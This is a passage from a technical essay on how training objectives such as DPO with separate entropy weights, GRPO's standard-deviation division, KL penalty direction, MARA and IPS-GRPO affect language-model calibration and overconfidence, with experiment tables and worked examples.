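A more informative test in preference-based training changes only part of the penalty. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum and colleagues proposed and tested separate weights for the penalty's entropy and reference terms. They trained copies of a supervised fine-tuned Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback, a large set of preference comparisons, keeping the reference weight β at 0.1 and varying the entropy weight α. Setting α equal to β gives ordinary DPO.

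They measured answer probability on MMLU and on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test built around common misconceptions. ECE was clearly worse after ordinary DPO than in the starting model. As α rose, ECE fell and soon dropped below the starting model's, while accuracy stayed about the same or improved slightly. They trained every copy on the same comparisons, with the same biases, so changing the objective was enough to repair calibration on these tests.

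The experiment is less decisive about the original cause. In theory, the new optimum is the DPO distribution with a temperature of α/β applied to whole responses. When the answer is a single letter, this is ordinary temperature scaling, which Kadavath and colleagues had already found to work after RLHF. A larger α also shrinks the effect of any fault in the reward, since each unit of reward difference now adds 1/α to the log-odds instead of 1/β. ECE also ended up below the starting model's, so part of the improvement probably came from correcting overconfidence from before DPO.

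A larger entropy weight can also make long answers worse. On the easier GSM8K problems, ordinary DPO solved 34.2% in a single attempt, while training with α = 1.2β solved 21.9%. Slocum and colleagues prove that at α = 1, which is 10β here, the model would match the raters' preferences except for a weak pull towards the reference model. They trained chat models with α as high as 11β, but found that quality declined when α/β was high and recommend an intermediate ratio.

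### One line of GRPO

The clearest evidence that an optimizer can cause overconfidence comes from *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, in which Bereket and Leskovec trained models to predict chance outcomes. The model outputs a probability p̂ that an event will happen, and its reward is log(p̂) if the event happens and log(1 − p̂) if it doesn't. This log-likelihood reward is a proper scoring rule.

Their first task used 10,000 invented questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own rate of positive answers, drawn at random between 0 and 1. The "language model" was a table of adjustable probabilities for choosing one of 99 tokens, which stood for 1% to 99%. In the second task, Qwen3-4B reasoned about real experiments in which biologists had reduced the activity of one gene in human cells. It estimated, again from 1% to 99%, how likely the reduction was to have a strong effect on a given pattern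 of gene activity. The test used genes absent from training.

They compared four algorithms. PPO compares each response's reward with a second network's prediction, and RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) compares it with the average reward of the other responses in its group. The other two were standard GRPO and GRPO without division by the standard deviation. AUROC here is the chance that an event that happened had a higher stated probability than one that didn't.

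| Algorithm | ECE, invented data | AUROC, invented data | ECE, gene data | AUROC, gene data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

On the synthetic data, standard GRPO learned to state 99% for every category with a rate above one half and 1% for every category below it. The rates above one half average about 75%, so the expected gap is roughly 0.24. Accuracy was the same for all four algorithms because it depends only on which side of 50% a prediction falls. Clipping, which limits the size of each update, made almost no difference at any setting tested.

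The gene experiment may overstate how badly GRPO does in practice. GRPO's validation reward began to fall early in training, but Bereket and Leskovec evaluated it at the same late checkpoint as the other algorithms to see where it would settle. A developer who stopped at the best validation reward would probably have had a less overconfident model.

### Why the division favors extreme predictions

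All the predictions in a group are scored against the same outcome. Suppose the event has a 70% chance and a group contains two predictions, 70% and 90%. The next table shows the rewards and the advantage of the 90% prediction, before and after dividing by the standard deviation.

| Outcome | Chance | Reward for "70%" | Reward for "90%" | Advantage of "90%", undivided | Advantage of "90%", divided |
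|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 0.7 | −0.357 | −0.105 | +0.126 | +1 |
| Event does not happen | 0.3 | −1.204 | −2.303 | −0.549 | −1 |
| Average | | −0.611 | −0.765 | −0.077 | +0.40 |

The log score gives the 90% prediction a large penalty when the event doesn't happen, which discourages overconfidence. But the rewards in the group are also much further apart in that case, so dividing by their larger standard deviation removes the extra penalty. The 90% prediction then gains as much when the event happens as it loses when it doesn't. Since the event happens 70% of the time, training reinforces the 90% prediction.

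The same thing happens in larger groups. Let p be the true chance, m the average prediction in the group and s the standard deviation of the predictions. If the predictions lie close together, one can treat the reward as a straight line near m, with a slope of 1/m when the event happens and −1/(1 − m) when it doesn't. The expected advantage of a prediction p̂ is then approximately

without the division: (p̂ − m) × (p − m) / (m × (1 − m))

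with the division: (p̂ − m) × (2p − 1) / s

Without the division, the expression is zero when m = p, so training settles at the true probability. With the division, the slopes cancel, and the direction of the update depends only on whether p is above one half. If it is, higher predictions always have a positive advantage, whatever the model currently predicts. The factor 2p − 1 is also the difference in average reward between two answers under a 0/1 verifier, so the division in effect turns a proper scoring rule back into a reward for being on the right side of one half.

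Bereket and Leskovec derive a more general approximation and find the same bias in simulated advantages for a Brier reward. They suspect that it affects proper scoring rules in general. The straight-line argument supports this, because the slopes cancel for any smooth score. The bias could also affect rewards like RLCR's, which score a model's stated confidence in its own answer. Once a model gives the same answer in every response, each group is entirely right or entirely wrong, so all the stated confidences in a group are scored against the same outcome, as the predictions are here.

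PPO, RLOO and GRPO without division by the standard deviation all maximize expected reward, and each trained a nearly calibrated model on the gene data. Reward maximization therefore does not necessarily make stated probabilities overconfident. However, as with RLCR, a model whose stated probabilities are accurate may still have inflated answer probability or sample agreement when trained with a 0/1 reward.

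### The same division with a 0/1 reward

Removing the division should not cure overconfidence in ordinary outcome-based training. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* shows that with a 0/1 reward and large groups, the division changes what training maximizes on each question. In place of the share of right responses, x, it maximizes

2 × arcsin(√x)

In the 70/30 example, let q be the model's probability of answering A. The share of right responses is q on 70% of the questions and 1 − q on the rest. Averaged over all the questions, the new objective, like expected reward, still rises until q reaches 100%. The division makes the rise steeper when the model is nearly certain, which makes any penalty weaker by comparison.

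The penalty in standard GRPO is also different from what its name suggests. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, examine the usual estimate of the KL, which for each sampled response is

π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1

Averaged over the model's own samples, this equals the reverse KL. But GRPO differentiates the expression for responses it has already drawn and ignores how an update changes which responses the model will draw next. The gradient that results is the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), the forward KL. (Vojnovic and Yun call this direction "reverse", against the more common usage.)

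Many outcome-based runs may therefore already use, by default, the forward KL that some researchers recommend in place of reverse KL. For example, if the GRPO run in the three-way comparison by Xie and colleagues used the standard penalty, the model became nearly certain of its answers under what was effectively a forward KL. A mode-seeking penalty can't be necessary for overconfidence in such runs.

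Vojnovic and Yun give 0.04 as the default penalty weight in TRL, a widely used training library. In the 70/30 example, maximizing expected reward with a forward-KL penalty of that weight gives A a probability of 97.2%. Adding the division, with very large groups, raises this to 99.9%. A is right 70% of the time in both cases, so the overconfidence is already about 27 percentage points without the division, which adds less than 3 more.

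### Experiments that measured diversity

Most researchers who change the penalty in outcome-based training want the model to keep finding different solutions, and they usually measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li et al. (2026) replaced the reverse KL with a forward KL or a Jensen-Shannon divergence, computed on responses from the starting model. This keeps training the model on what it could already do. On mathematics and on writing database queries, the change improved both single-attempt accuracy and pass@k, and it prevented the model from forgetting other skills. The paper's main results do not include calibration.

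Yao and colleagues found the opposite ranking in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with their own version of the penalty, which penalizes each token for the drift it causes later in the response. In one comparison, reverse KL had a higher pass@16 than forward KL on five of six mathematics tests, averaging 52.4% against 47.8%. Adding the usual KL loss to GRPO raised pass@16 on all six tests for a model with 4 billion parameters but lowered it on all six for one with 30 billion. The main experiments track accuracy, entropy and drift, but not calibration.

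*SAGE* (2026) surveys attempts to weaken or replace the penalty and concludes that they often improve pass@k but can make training unstable or lower single-attempt accuracy. If changing the divergence had a large and simple effect on concentration, the results would probably agree more.

Even consistent gains in pass@k would be weak evidence about calibration. Suppose a model answers a question wrong 99% of the time, always with the same answer, and right 1% of the time. Its pass@16 on that question is 15%. If training shifts these rates to 95% and 5%, pass@16 rises to 56%, but the model is still 95% confident in a wrong answer.

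Diversity can also grow without affecting confidence. A model that learns three ways to solve an equation gives more varied responses, but if all three end in the same answer, sample agreement is still 100%. And if a model was already calibrated, spreading its answers more widely makes it underconfident.

### Reweighting the rewards

Two methods change the reward for each response rather than the divergence. In one, GX-Chen and colleagues propose MARA (mode anchored reward augmentation), which raises the reward of good responses that the reference model rarely gives, until all good responses are equally likely in the target distribution. The method works with either direction of the divergence penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues report that it increases diversity without reducing quality on language tasks, with and without a verifier, and in molecule design. These results do not include calibration.

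MARA should do little for calibration on questions with a single right answer. For these questions, the only good responses are different ways of reaching that answer, and MARA spreads probability among them. In the 70/30 example, each answer has only one wording, so there are no alternatives to spread probability among, and the target under a reverse KL still gives A a probability of 99.2% at β = 0.1.

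*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes IPS-GRPO, which divides the reward of each response by the share of its group that reached the same outcome. Sinha, Elango and Liu tested it on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with many valid solutions, such as listing the causal diagrams that fit some experimental data. They compared it with GRPO and with FlowRL, which trains a model to match a distribution defined by the rewards instead of maximizing them. The figures are the share of all valid solutions each model found.

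| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal diagrams | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
| Three-dimensional reconstruction | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Logical rules for genetics | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

In a separate drug design test, it found 7,371 distinct molecules above a reward threshold, compared with 5,695 for an established method. All of these are measures of coverage and reward, not overconfidence, which is different from collapsing onto one of several valid solutions.

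FlowRL's failure to beat GRPO on two of the three tasks is also hard to interpret for calibration, because matching a distribution calibrates a model only if the distribution is calibrated. In the 70/30 example, a target proportional to the average reward gives A a probability of exactly 70%, but one proportional to exp(reward/0.1) gives it 98.2%. A model that matched the second target perfectly would be badly overconfident.

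The size of an entropy bonus matters in a similar way. Without a KL penalty, an entropy bonus with weight α gives A log-odds of 0.4/α under a verifier. A weight of 0.47 would restore A's probability to 70%, whereas a weight of 0.001 would produce log-odds of 400. Slocum and colleagues remark that the bonuses common in reinforcement learning are orders of magnitude smaller than theirs. The shared-cause account predicts that a model trained with such a small bonus will stay overconfident.

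### A test that keeps the verifier

The idea behind IPS-GRPO suggests a sharp test of calibration, though the published algorithm would not provide it. If a question has one right answer, which the model gives with probability q, then under inverse scaling the reward for that answer is 1/q instead of 1. The 1/q cancels the probability q of sampling the answer, so the average update follows the gradient of log(q), as it does in training on log loss. Reinforcement learning with this reward should therefore calibrate the model as log loss does, and in the 70/30 example it settles at 70%.

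But IPS-GRPO passes the scaled rewards to standard GRPO, which divides by their standard deviation. Suppose again that six of eight responses are right. Each right response now earns 8/6, or 1.33, the group average is 1, and the standard deviation is 0.58. The advantages are +0.58 for the right responses and −1.73 for the wrong ones, the same as in GRPO without scaling. Whenever only one answer earns a reward, the scaling multiplies every reward in the group by the same number, and the division cancels that number. The method still works on HypoSpace because different valid solutions there receive different multipliers.

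Dropping the division would make the method a test of the objective. Two copies of a model would train on the same questions with the same verifier, but one would have its rewards scaled by the inverse of how often each answer appeared. With groups of eight, the scaled copy should settle at about 72% in the 70/30 example, slightly above 70% because a group with no right response provides no training signal. The ordinary copy should approach 100%. If the scaled copy became just as overconfident, something other than the linearity of expected reward would have to be the cause.
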